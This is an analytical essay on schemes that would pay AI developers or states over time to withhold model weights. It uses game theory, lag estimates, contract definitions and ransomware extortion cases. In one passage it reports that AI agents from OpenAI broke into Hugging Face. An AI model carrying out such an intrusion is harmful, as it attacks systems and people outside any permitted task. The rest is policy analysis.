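# Paying developers and states over time not to release AI model weights

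## Open weights, holdouts and payment for restraint

Payment for restraint is an arrangement in which a government, firm or coalition gives a developer or state something of value over time, and the recipient in return does not publish the weights of a capable AI model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* compares them to dials whose settings shape the model's output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and adjust the weights further, which is called fine-tuning. An open release makes the weights available for anyone to download. This is narrower than open source, which by its usual definition also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes such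 an account.

Most people instead use AI models through hosted access, where the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. The user sends a request over the internet and receives only the answer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a host can watch for abuse, limit the rate of use, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. None of this works on a downloaded copy, whose owner can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the file on without the developer knowing. The French company Mistral warned users about this in late 2026, when it opened the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4. According to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the protections on Mistral's hosted service do not carry over automatically, and whoever runs the model locally has to build new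 ones. A developer can reverse a decision to withhold weights but not a decision to release them, because nobody can recall the copies.

Those who want the most capable weights withheld mostly cite this loss of control and their worries about particular capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a model with expert-level knowledge of virology, which could let people without expertise engineer a biological weapon. It concludes that releasing the weights of any model able to create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells hosted access to its Claude models, wrote that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population against that virus takes years even in the best case. He asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models,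 open and closed, before release, but not for a ban on open weights.

Governments have taken less definite positions than the researchers. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but, according to Mozilla, decided against it. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping both encouraged openness and called for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets this as a tension that Beijing has not yet resolved.

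### The holdout problem

A holdout is a developer or state that can release capable weights and is not bound by an agreement others have made to keep the weights of dangerous models private. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) states that if a single developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious actors can use that model instead. The others' restraint then achieves very little, because copying a file costs almost nothing and one public copy can serve everybody.

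A payer who reaches only some of the holdouts buys only a delay, because the public gets the capability as soon as any one developer releases it. If each developer releases at a constant and independent yearly rate, the rates add up, and the expected wait is one divided by their sum. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the same rule for the several routes by which an attacker might obtain a substitute for a withheld model. Suppose three developers each have a rate of 0.5 a year, so that each alone would release after two years on average. Their combined rate is 1.5, and the expected wait is eight months. Paying one of them to withhold extends the expected wait to twelve months, and paying a second extends it to twenty-four. The release is prevented only if the third also accepts.

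The first payment therefore buys four months and the second buys a year, although the payer may have spent the same on each. Because the last developer's restraint is worth the most, every developer has a reason to delay signing. The numbers are invented, and the assumption that developers decide independently is surely too simple, since one firm's release can provoke a rival's or make it pointless. Commey's list of routes also includes theft, leakage and distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one), and paying a developer not to publish doesn't prevent any of these.

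The potential holdouts of late 2026 sit under several governments.

- **China.** The laboratory Moonshot AI has released Kimi K3. Webster argues that the Chinese government could have stopped this, by law or otherwise, and infers that officials did not regard the release as an unacceptable risk. Draft export rules aside, then, Beijing has so far let its laboratories publish.
- **Europe.** Mistral is the obvious example, with France as the state behind it. The United States temporarily restricted distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the report on Large 4 connects that episode with a rising demand for European AI that does not depend on American export controls. A French government would presumably weigh this before agreeing to any restraint.
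- **The United States.** Amazon had unveiled its first open-weight model by December 2026, as UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* relates from CNBC's reporting. The federal government has not tried to prevent such releases. Its framework for reviewing advanced models relies on voluntary cooperation, and according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) its text disclaims any restriction on open models once a developer has released them.

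These models are already public, so an agreement could only cover their successors. Developers also often release models for benefits other than direct revenue. Webster mentions attention, investment and talent for Chinese start-ups, and adds that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many users themselves while also training the next model. Chip makers profit from every additional model that somebody runs, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. An offer that only replaced lost licence fees would probably be too low.

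### The case for release

Many people in the industry think restraint would be a mistake even if no one had to be paid for it. On 24 July 2026 a large group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined after the first day. Anthropic did not sign.

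The signatories argue that open weights keep prices down, help customers avoid depending on one supplier, and let universities, start-ups and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models that they can inspect and adapt. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on only a few of them concentrates the risk.

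The point about defenders draws on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial closed models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. This is good evidence that defenders need some capable model they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that they need the most capable weights in existence, since GLM-5.2 was enough. Amodei accepts much of the letter but thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders.

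In Commey's model, this disagreement depends on who could get a similar capability elsewhere, because withholding delays only those who could not. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years. One year on, an immediate release would therefore have raised the defenders' chance of having the capability by about 50 percentage points and the sophisticated attackers' chance by only about 39. Casual attackers have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly the whole capability from a release. Commey does not claim that release is better overall, and says that casual misuse or irreversible losses can reverse the ranking of release and withholding. His rates are also assumptions rather than measurements. The model does establish that a payer needs to know who else can get the capability, and how soon, before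 paying anyone to withhold it.

Two further objections concern the policy rather than the estimate of harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights with encryption software, whose export the United States failed to control in the 1990s because code is so easy to copy, and recommends governing the hardware instead. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restriction is the greater danger because it harms innovation and liberty. A voluntary payment avoids part of the second objection, since a developer that values openness can refuse the money, but the first still applies. Mozilla, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag of open models behind closed ones at about four months. If that lag persists and other developers keep releasing weights, paying one frontier laboratory to withhold its own might delay open access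 to similar capabilities by little more than four months.

In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed rewarding American laboratories for releasing model weights. The laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, which would legally protect them when they cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Congress would grant it to laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Gupta, Fuller and Speer are mainly concerned that developers who want downloadable models now turn to Chinese ones by default.

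The safe harbour involves no payment, but it would still raise the price of restraint. If a laboratory would gain $100 million from releasing a model, and the safe harbour is worth another $30 million to it, anyone who wants the weights withheld has to pay more than $130 million. The two policies need not concern the same weights, since a laboratory could publish a lesser model to qualify for the safe harbour and accept payment for withholding its best one. They conflict when a model passes the evaluation but the payer would still prefer it private. The paper describes the range of models that are both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish as narrow.

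### Offers on the paying side

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the fullest treatment of paying for cooperation on AI. It examines how leading AI states and companies might share the resources for building AI, such as computing power, access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds. Most of the report concerns development and fairness between countries, but it also considers offering states these benefits on condition that they join agreements to reduce risk. It cites the precedent of "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. An AI version would form an alliance of countries committed to safe development and to keeping high-risk frontier models from spreading to non-members. That commitment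 would seem to rule out open release of those models, since anyone could then obtain them. The report does not propose a price or a payment schedule.

Dennis and colleagues also see difficulties that anyone paying for restraint would face. A leading state could renege, leaving a country that had planned on the benefits worse off than before. Sharing technology can backfire as well, because a lagging state that gets closer to the frontier may decide that the race is now worth entering. Cash only partly avoids this problem, because the recipient can spend it on chips. In GovAI's summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that a share of the proceeds leaves recipients the most freedom but faces significant practical hurdles, and that companies may resist giving up profits at all.

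Other proposals use different inducements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty ideas, describes a joint research laboratory for members and a certification scheme that lets states keep their access to markets if they meet its standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies mainly on putting pressure on outsiders through export controls on chips, diplomacy and economic sanctions. Like a payment, a sanction imposed after a release affects a holdout's choice, but it does so by making release less attractive rather than by rewarding restraint.

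None of these pays a developer or a state for each period that it leaves weights unpublished. No such scheme appears to be operating, and no proposal for one appears to have been published, though a private arrangement could exist without outsiders knowing. For now, evidence on how one might work has to come from formal models and from related cases, such as agreements about nuclear programmes, forests, stolen data and industrial subsidies.

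### Present value and the restraint condition

A payment scheme makes promises about future money, and people value future money at less than its face amount. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which a party marks it down. A sum X due in t years has a present value of X ÷ (1 + r)^t. With a discount rate of 10 per cent:

- $110 million due in one year is worth 110 ÷ 1.10 = $100 million today.
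- $110 million due in two years is worth 110 ÷ 1.10² ≈ $91 million today.

If a developer would gain $95 million by releasing its weights today and would get only the promised money by withholding them, it will wait for the payment due in one year but not for the one due in two. It can reconsider at any time, though. Six months later, the present value of the one-year payment has risen to about $105 million because the payment is closer. If a rival's failure has meanwhile raised the gain from release to $120 million, the developer does better by publishing.

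Let G(t) be the release gain at time t, and let V(t) be the continuation value, which is the present value at time t of everything the holdout expects to receive if it keeps withholding the weights, including future payments and any income from hosted access. The holdout keeps the weights private only as long as V(t) is at least G(t). This restraint condition has to hold throughout the agreement, because a single lapse is enough for a release. The problem is to design payments that meet it even as the release gain changes and when the holdout may doubt that the payer will keep paying.

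## What counts as a release and what cannot be undone

An open release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies, one-shot because a developer can release a given model only once, and always available because the option has no expiry date. Each property creates a different problem for anyone who pays for restraint, though people often treat the three as one.

### Irreversible, one-shot and always available

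Hosted access is reversible. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not verify every user's nationality in real time. If someone had been paying Anthropic to keep those models offline and Anthropic had broken the agreement, it could have switched them off again, and the payer could have reduced the payment and continued the agreement.

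A developer or state that publishes weights in breach of an agreement can't undo the release. A licence on the published weights offers little protection because its terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A penalty for release therefore has to work in advance, by making the holdout expect to lose more than it would gain. Collecting the penalty afterwards may discourage other holdouts, but it doesn't restore what the payer was paying for.

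A loss can be irreversible without happening all at once. An old forest takes a century or more to grow back, but its owner can fell it a little at a time. If a payer offers $1 million a year to keep 1,000 hectares standing and the owner fells ten, the payer can deduct $10,000 and keep paying for the other 990. The payer also learns something about the owner's reliability while most of the forest is still there. One per cent of a model's weights is useless on its own, so a developer's first breach is usually to release the whole model, with no smaller breach beforehand to warn the payer.

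A developer or state that publishes a model gives up every later payment for withholding it. The threat to stop paying is therefore strongest just before a release and has no force once the model is out.

The third property is constant availability, meaning that a developer can release its weights at any time. A firm paid to stay out of an auction has done all it promised when the auction closes, but a developer that has kept its weights private for a year can still release them the next day. Its position resembles a perpetual American option in finance, which the holder may exercise on any date and which never expires. A payment for last year's restraint gives the developer no reason to keep withholding the weights, so the size of a single payment matters less than the stream of payments that follows it.

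A developer can release a model's weights only once, but it can make that choice again with each new model. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Anyone paying Moonshot to withhold weights would therefore have had a new model to cover about every six months, while Moonshot could still have released any model it had not yet published. A payer that fails to prevent one release gets a second chance, because the developer may still accept money to withhold its next model.

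The timing is hard to write into a contract, though. Moonshot expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, and its rival Z.ai is behind schedule with GLM-5.5. Under an agreement with fixed payment dates, funders could pay for models that do not yet exist.

Developers also delay releases for their own reasons. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. Commey records that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, and that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening hosted access. Anyone who had paid for the first eight months of GPT-2's delay would have paid for a delay that was going to happen anyway.

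### What fades and what lasts

The release gain usually falls with time. A developer that publishes to attract attention, customers or recruits needs a model that people still want, and newer models reduce demand for it. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were about 8 points apart. If a release gain of $100 million halves every six months, it falls to $25 million after one year and about $6 million after two. This rate of decline is invented, and the actual decline may not be smooth, since a rival's failure can raise the gain for a while.

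The harm that the payer fears depends on whether the targets are still vulnerable and whether attackers can get the same capability elsewhere, not on how far the frontier has moved. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A model that can break into a hospital's old software stays dangerous to that hospital until somebody replaces the software, even if better models have come out since.

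An October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows the same dependence on defenders' speed over a much shorter period. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Delivering updates faster would reduce this danger, but releasing a more capable model would not.

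With the largest models, the harm may grow for a time after release. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running Kimi K3, and Mozilla describes the model as open but not runnable by most who hold it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But people keep the copies they have downloaded, and more of them will be able to run the model as hardware gets cheaper or someone produces a smaller version.

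When better models exist but are available only through hosted access, a holdout's gain from releasing its model may have shrunk a good deal, while the harm a release would do has hardly changed. The holdout then gives up little relative to the harm prevented, so a payer who stopped paying because the model was no longer at the frontier would be stopping at the wrong time. Both the gain and the harm largely disappear once another developer publishes an equal model, because a release would then get little attention and the payer would have little left to prevent.

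### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how soon an equal open model will appear depend partly on the measure used. The usual measure is the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open model matching it.

The four-month average that Mozilla cites for general capability comes from Epoch AI, which measured it over the first five months of 2026 and also expressed it as 8 points on its index. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would need about seven months to gain 8 points, so it was probably advancing faster than usual then. Mozilla also made its own estimate of 4.4 months, using data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with 50% reliability.

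Both figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. The private results are also imperfect, because the testers often ran the Chinese models through third-party hosts, some of which may degrade the models' performance.

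A change to the index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models suggests the same. In October 2026 the firm moved 60 per cent of the index's weighting to private questions or hidden answers. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the gap between the leading model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. That open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised but not yet published. Models that people could already download trailed by 26 points. The new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, which may explain part of the increase.

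Estimates for cyber skills alone are mostly longer than four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw in a web application, and on multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short problems as a closed model released four months earlier. On the networks, it did about as well as one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on few networks, none with active defenders. In October, Epoch AI used its own cyber index to put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

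The nine-month figure in reports from November 2026 comes from an estimate inside the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Information reported the estimate from a single source, and SBS News' *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체* relayed it. By that estimate, the current gap is three to six months and could widen to nine if American companies completely blocked distillation of their models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* repeats the nine months. It also presents Epoch AI's six to seven months as a gap in intelligence generally, although Epoch AI measured only cyber skills.

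Open models' lag behind closed ones also grows between open releases. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the lag on the day an open model's weights come out, by comparing it with the earliest closed model of equal score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, gives lags of mostly two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release day. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the closed model it had matched was 93 days old.

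A payer needs to know how far open models lag behind closed ones in the particular capability it fears, measured on private tests. That lag applies only if the developer withholding its weights is a laboratory at the closed frontier. If the developer is Moonshot, which makes the strongest open models, withholding has an effect only until the next-best open developer catches up. None of these estimates measures how long that would take.

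### Whom withholding delays

The lag indicates when somebody will publish a substitute, but some people get one sooner than others. Commey builds his model around this difference. In it, a laboratory already has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and a planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses among four policies: permanent controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate open release with few restrictions. Sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders who lack the model look for substitutes and find them at constant rates.

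Commey counts access in discounted years, so that a year of access is worth less the later it comes. With his discount rate of 0.35 a year, having the model for ever from today is worth 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86 discounted years. If the laboratory withholds the model, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ loses 1 ÷ (λ + 0.35) of them. His baseline rates then give these losses:

- Sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) lose about 0.77 discounted years.
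- Ordinary defenders (λ = 0.70) lose about 0.95.
- Casual attackers (λ close to 0) lose nearly all 2.86.

If a hostile state already has a comparable model, paying to prevent a release gives no protection against that state and may deprive some defenders of a useful tool.

At the baseline values, the best policy is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it with safeguards after 1.72 years. It scores −1.067 on Commey's welfare scale, which is only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards (−1.112) but clearly better than permanent control (−1.459). Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed.

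He then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, the delayed release in 31.3 per cent and permanent control in 18.3 per cent. The share for permanent control fell to 7.7 per cent when he narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32.3 per cent when he widened them, so these percentages reflect the chosen ranges more than the world. The effect of casual misuse is more informative. Permanent control came out best in 2.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and in 38.2 per cent in the highest. This suggests that long payments make most sense for a model that could let untrained people do great damage.

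A delay also has to be used. Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders put protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the planned release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the delay lasts τ years, the chance is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

At his baseline (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), a three-month delay gives a chance of about 42 per cent, a one-year delay about 70 per cent, and an endless delay only 72 per cent. With slow defenders and fast attackers (μ = 0.5 and λ = 4), a one-year delay gives 11 per cent, and more time adds almost nothing. In that case, a payer would do better to spend money on helping defenders deploy than on a second year of restraint.

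Two of Commey's assumptions are important here. The first is that the laboratory can commit to the policy it announces, which is what a payment scheme has to bring about. The second is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, the most likely substitute may be another developer's open release, which would reach both groups on the same day. The defenders' disadvantage would then be smaller than in Commey's model, and would come mainly from routes such as theft and distillation, which suit well-resourced attackers.

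### Defining the trigger

An agreement has to say which event stops payment or triggers a forfeit. It could say that a release occurs when the public can download the covered weights, or a model that the holdout derived from them and that exceeds an agreed score on agreed tests, no matter who uploaded the file. A rule that only forbids the holdout from publishing the weights would cover just the simplest case.

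Two leaks show why the last clause is there. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, said a few days later that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Neither developer had published the weights, but the public had them, and a payer would have had no reason to keep paying for their secrecy.

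An agreement needs separate triggers for stopping future payments and for forfeiting money already earned. Payments for a model should stop once its weights are publicly available, regardless of fault. Forfeiture should also require that the recipient was responsible for the release. If a leak never led to forfeiture, a recipient that wanted to publish could stage one and keep the money. But a payer tired of paying would benefit from a theft if every leak led to forfeiture, and might not try very hard to prevent one.

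The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold a copy of the weights. Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, and only in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An agreement could require similar controls for any outside testing, so that testers use the model without receiving the weights.

Theft differs from a leak as long as the thief keeps the weights private. An intelligence service that steals a model no longer needs a public release to get it, but casual attackers still don't have it, so the payer is still getting the protection from them that it paid for. It would make sense to require the holdout to report the theft promptly, and to keep paying it until the weights become public.

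A covert transfer to one ally also leaves the public without a copy, so the definition above would miss it. For the payer, this is worse than a theft, because the holdout chose to do it and the ally, which has signed nothing, can publish the weights at any time. The agreement should forbid transferring the weights to anyone not on an agreed list. But the payer is unlikely to detect a breach, since a state can carry a copy across a border on a few disks and neither side has any reason to disclose it.

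Derived models are harder to define. A digital fingerprint of the file would identify an exact copy, but any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The leaked Mistral file, for example, was quantised, meaning it stored the weights at lower precision to save space. Distillation goes further, because it trains a new and usually smaller model. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* explains that distillation cannot reproduce all the capabilities of a leading model but can preserve selected skills. A holdout could therefore keep its large model private and publish a small one that retained the skill the payer feared.

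This is why the definition includes a test score. Government institutes, including UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already run suitable tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluated that model while its weights were still due for release. The score should apply to models that the holdout makes. Outsiders can distil a hosted model without permission, and Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected attempts to do so. If an outsider publishes the distilled model, the payer may reasonably stop paying, but the holdout hasn't broken its promise.

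The agreement needs an exception for older models, or the payer will end up paying to keep models secret that no longer matter. It could let the holdout publish an old model once another developer's open model matches it on the agreed tests. Age alone is a poor criterion, because an old set of weights can be the starting point for a much stronger model. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. The tests would therefore have to allow for what a skilled user could add to the old model.

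### Proving who released the weights

A payer can usually detect an open release, because the payer can find any file that the public can find, and a developer seeking attention or customers will advertise it. An inspector can confirm which model was released by comparing the file with a reference copy, or by comparing the model's answers with those of the developer's hosted service.

The file provides much less evidence of who uploaded it. A copy from the developer's own server is identical to one from a thief's, and an employee who uploads the weights anonymously may be acting on orders, out of conviction or for money. The agreement can make the holdout responsible for its staff, much as the law often makes employers responsible for what employees do at work. The payer then doesn't have to prove the uploader's motive, but still has to show that the uploader was an employee.

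Watermarks help a little, because a developer can give each tester a slightly different copy and trace a leaked file to the tester who received it. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral copy carried a watermark. But a watermark doesn't identify the person who took the copy, and a developer that knows every tester's mark could publish a marked copy itself and blame the tester. The developer also holds the access logs that might show who leaked it, unless the agreement gives them to an outside inspector from the start.

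Whether a holdout would want to release anonymously depends on how it would gain from the release. A start-up that wants credit for its model loses much of the benefit by staying anonymous, although it can claim the model after a supposed leak, as Mistral did after a leak that it described as real. A state that wants to undercut a rival's hosted business doesn't need credit, and neither does a chip maker that wants more people running models. These holdouts also have the most to gain from a convincing denial. The parties have to agree in advance who bears the burden of proof, and whoever holds the money when a leak occurs will need a rule for leaks that nobody can explain.

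## Why one payment is not enough, and how large the stream must be

Suppose a payer and a holdout have agreed on what counts as a release and how to prove one. A holdout that can release at any time could take a single payment and publish the next day. Paying it $1.5 billion to forgo a gain of $1 billion would not help unless somebody could punish it or take the money back.

### Threats without commitment

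In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) analysed this problem for threats in general. In their model, neither the threatener nor the victim can make a binding promise. The threatener can't commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses to pay, or to holding back if the victim pays. It can carry out the threat only once.

The game runs in periods, which University of Helsinki's *Schelling on bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, works through in this order:

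1. The victim chooses how much to pay, which may be nothing.
2. The threatener keeps the money and decides whether to carry out the threat. If it does, it gains b, the victim loses L, and the game ends. If it does not, a new period begins.

A company that wants to publish its own work and a government that would prefer it didn't have incentives with the same structure as those of a threatener and a victim, although those words are harsh here. Release takes the place of the threat, and it also fits the assumption that the threat works only once.

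Now suppose that b is positive and both sides know the game will last ten periods. In the tenth, the threatener gains b by carrying out the threat, whatever the victim has just paid, and has no future payments to lose. The victim foresees this and pays nothing. In the ninth period, the threatener knows that no payment is coming in the tenth, so waiting would only let it collect b one period later. That is worth db today, where d is the discount factor, the present value of a dollar due one period from now. Since d is less than 1, the threatener acts in the ninth period, and the victim again pays nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The threatener therefore carries out the threat in the first period without having been paid, and would do the same if the game had a thousand periods.

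Both sides may lose by this. If b is $100 million and L is $300 million, a payment of $200 million for permanent restraint would leave each side $100 million better off, but neither can convince the other that it will keep the bargain. A five-year agreement about weights has the same weakness if only the parties' own interests enforce it.

A fading release gain doesn't solve the problem if both sides know the date on which it will reach zero. From that date the payer has no reason to pay, because the holdout no longer wants to release. Just before that date, the holdout expects no more money and still has something to gain, so it releases. As before, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier period, back to the start.

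Without a known last period, a stream of payments can sustain restraint. Suppose the victim pays p in every period until the threatener acts. Having taken the current payment, the threatener compares b with the payments still to come, which are worth dp + d²p + d³p and so on, or dp ÷ (1 − d) in total. Waiting pays when

dp ÷ (1 − d) ≥ b.

With d at 0.9 and b at $100 million, p must be at least $11.1 million. The Helsinki slides give a lower minimum, (1 − d)b, or $10 million, because they include the current payment. That would be correct if the threatener were paid only after waiting, but in the order of moves above, the threatener is paid first.

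The victim, too, will agree to pay p every period, starting now, only if the total cost, p ÷ (1 − d), is no more than L. With L at $300 million, the victim will pay up to $30 million a period. Any payment between $11.1 million and $30 million can therefore sustain the bargain, provided the victim expects the threat to be carried out if it misses a payment, and the threatener expects that a victim who has missed one payment will not pay again.

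The game with no known end also has a bad equilibrium, in which the victim doesn't pay and the threatener acts at once. A threatener who expects no payments has no reason to wait, and a victim who expects it to act at once has no reason to pay, so neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. An unlimited horizon therefore makes restraint possible but not certain, and the model can't be used to predict how two parties who distrust each other would move from the bad equilibrium to a good one.

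*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) extends the model to continuous time and applies it to countries that buy peace, as medieval cities did by paying their stronger neighbours every year. The payer can change the flow of money only gradually, and the only stream that lasts is the smallest one that keeps the peace. If the payer has been giving more than this minimum and trims the flow slightly, the recipient does better to wait, even if it threatened war over any cut, because it is still receiving more than it needs to prefer peace. The payer knows this and can keep trimming until the recipient is indifferent between war and peace. This result favours anyone paying for restraint, but it assumes that the recipient can only release everything or nothing.

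### Victims who paid once

The closest real test of a single payment is extortion by criminals who steal a company's files and demand money not to publish them. Like weights, the files are easy to copy and impossible to recall.

In February 2024 a cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, disrupted pharmacies and doctors' offices across the United States. The chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group, later confirmed that the company had paid a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin to the criminal group BlackCat, according to CBS News. By early March, Krebs on Security (2024) was reporting a complaint from an affiliate who claimed to have given BlackCat access to the network. He said that BlackCat had cheated him of his share and that he still had the data. In April a new group, RansomHub, claimed to hold four terabytes of the data and demanded a second payment.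 BenefitsPRO's *Change Healthcare’s stolen ‘private’ patient data leaked by ransomware group* (2024) describes how RansomHub also published some of the files, including patient records. According to SecurityWeek, RansomHub made the second demand because the unpaid affiliate had joined it, and the large, quick first payment probably persuaded the criminals that the company would pay again.

UnitedHealth paid one holder of the data while someone else kept a copy. A payer could make the same mistake with a developer whose partners also have copies of its weights. BlackCat appears to have shut down after the affiliate's complaint. If it already planned to close when it took the $22 million, it had no future payments to protect.

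In December 2024, a hacker stole the data of more than 60 million students and nine million teachers from PowerSchool, whose software manages student records. PowerSchool paid a ransom, and the hacker supplied a video that supposedly showed the files being deleted, according to The Record's *Despite ransom payment, PowerSchool hacker now extorting individual school districts*. The company told its clients that it had observed the deletion and expected no further spread, according to *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand*, by the blogger Dissent (2025). In May 2025, somebody began sending individual school districts samples of the data and demanding money. PowerSchool attributed these demands to the same hacker. Staff in more than 20 North Carolina districts were asked for bitcoin, according to Whiteboard Advisors. The new demands went to people who had not paid before. A holdout could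 likewise take one government's money for not releasing model weights, then ask another government to pay for the same restraint.

PowerSchool had tried to buy the destruction of the files, which would have made one payment enough. Likewise, a holdout that provably deleted every copy of its weights would have nothing left to release. But a video of a deletion shows only that one copy is gone, and a developer would find it just as hard to prove that it had no backup. Deleting every copy would also force the developer to stop selling hosted access to the model.

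Evidence from seized computers is less anecdotal. When police took over the systems of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world’s most harmful ransomware group*. Many advisers had recommended paying because they believed LockBit had a strong financial interest in keeping its word, according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) by Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to such attacks. The victims had paid for deletion, but LockBit still had the option to publish their data, although this does not prove that it would have published any of it.

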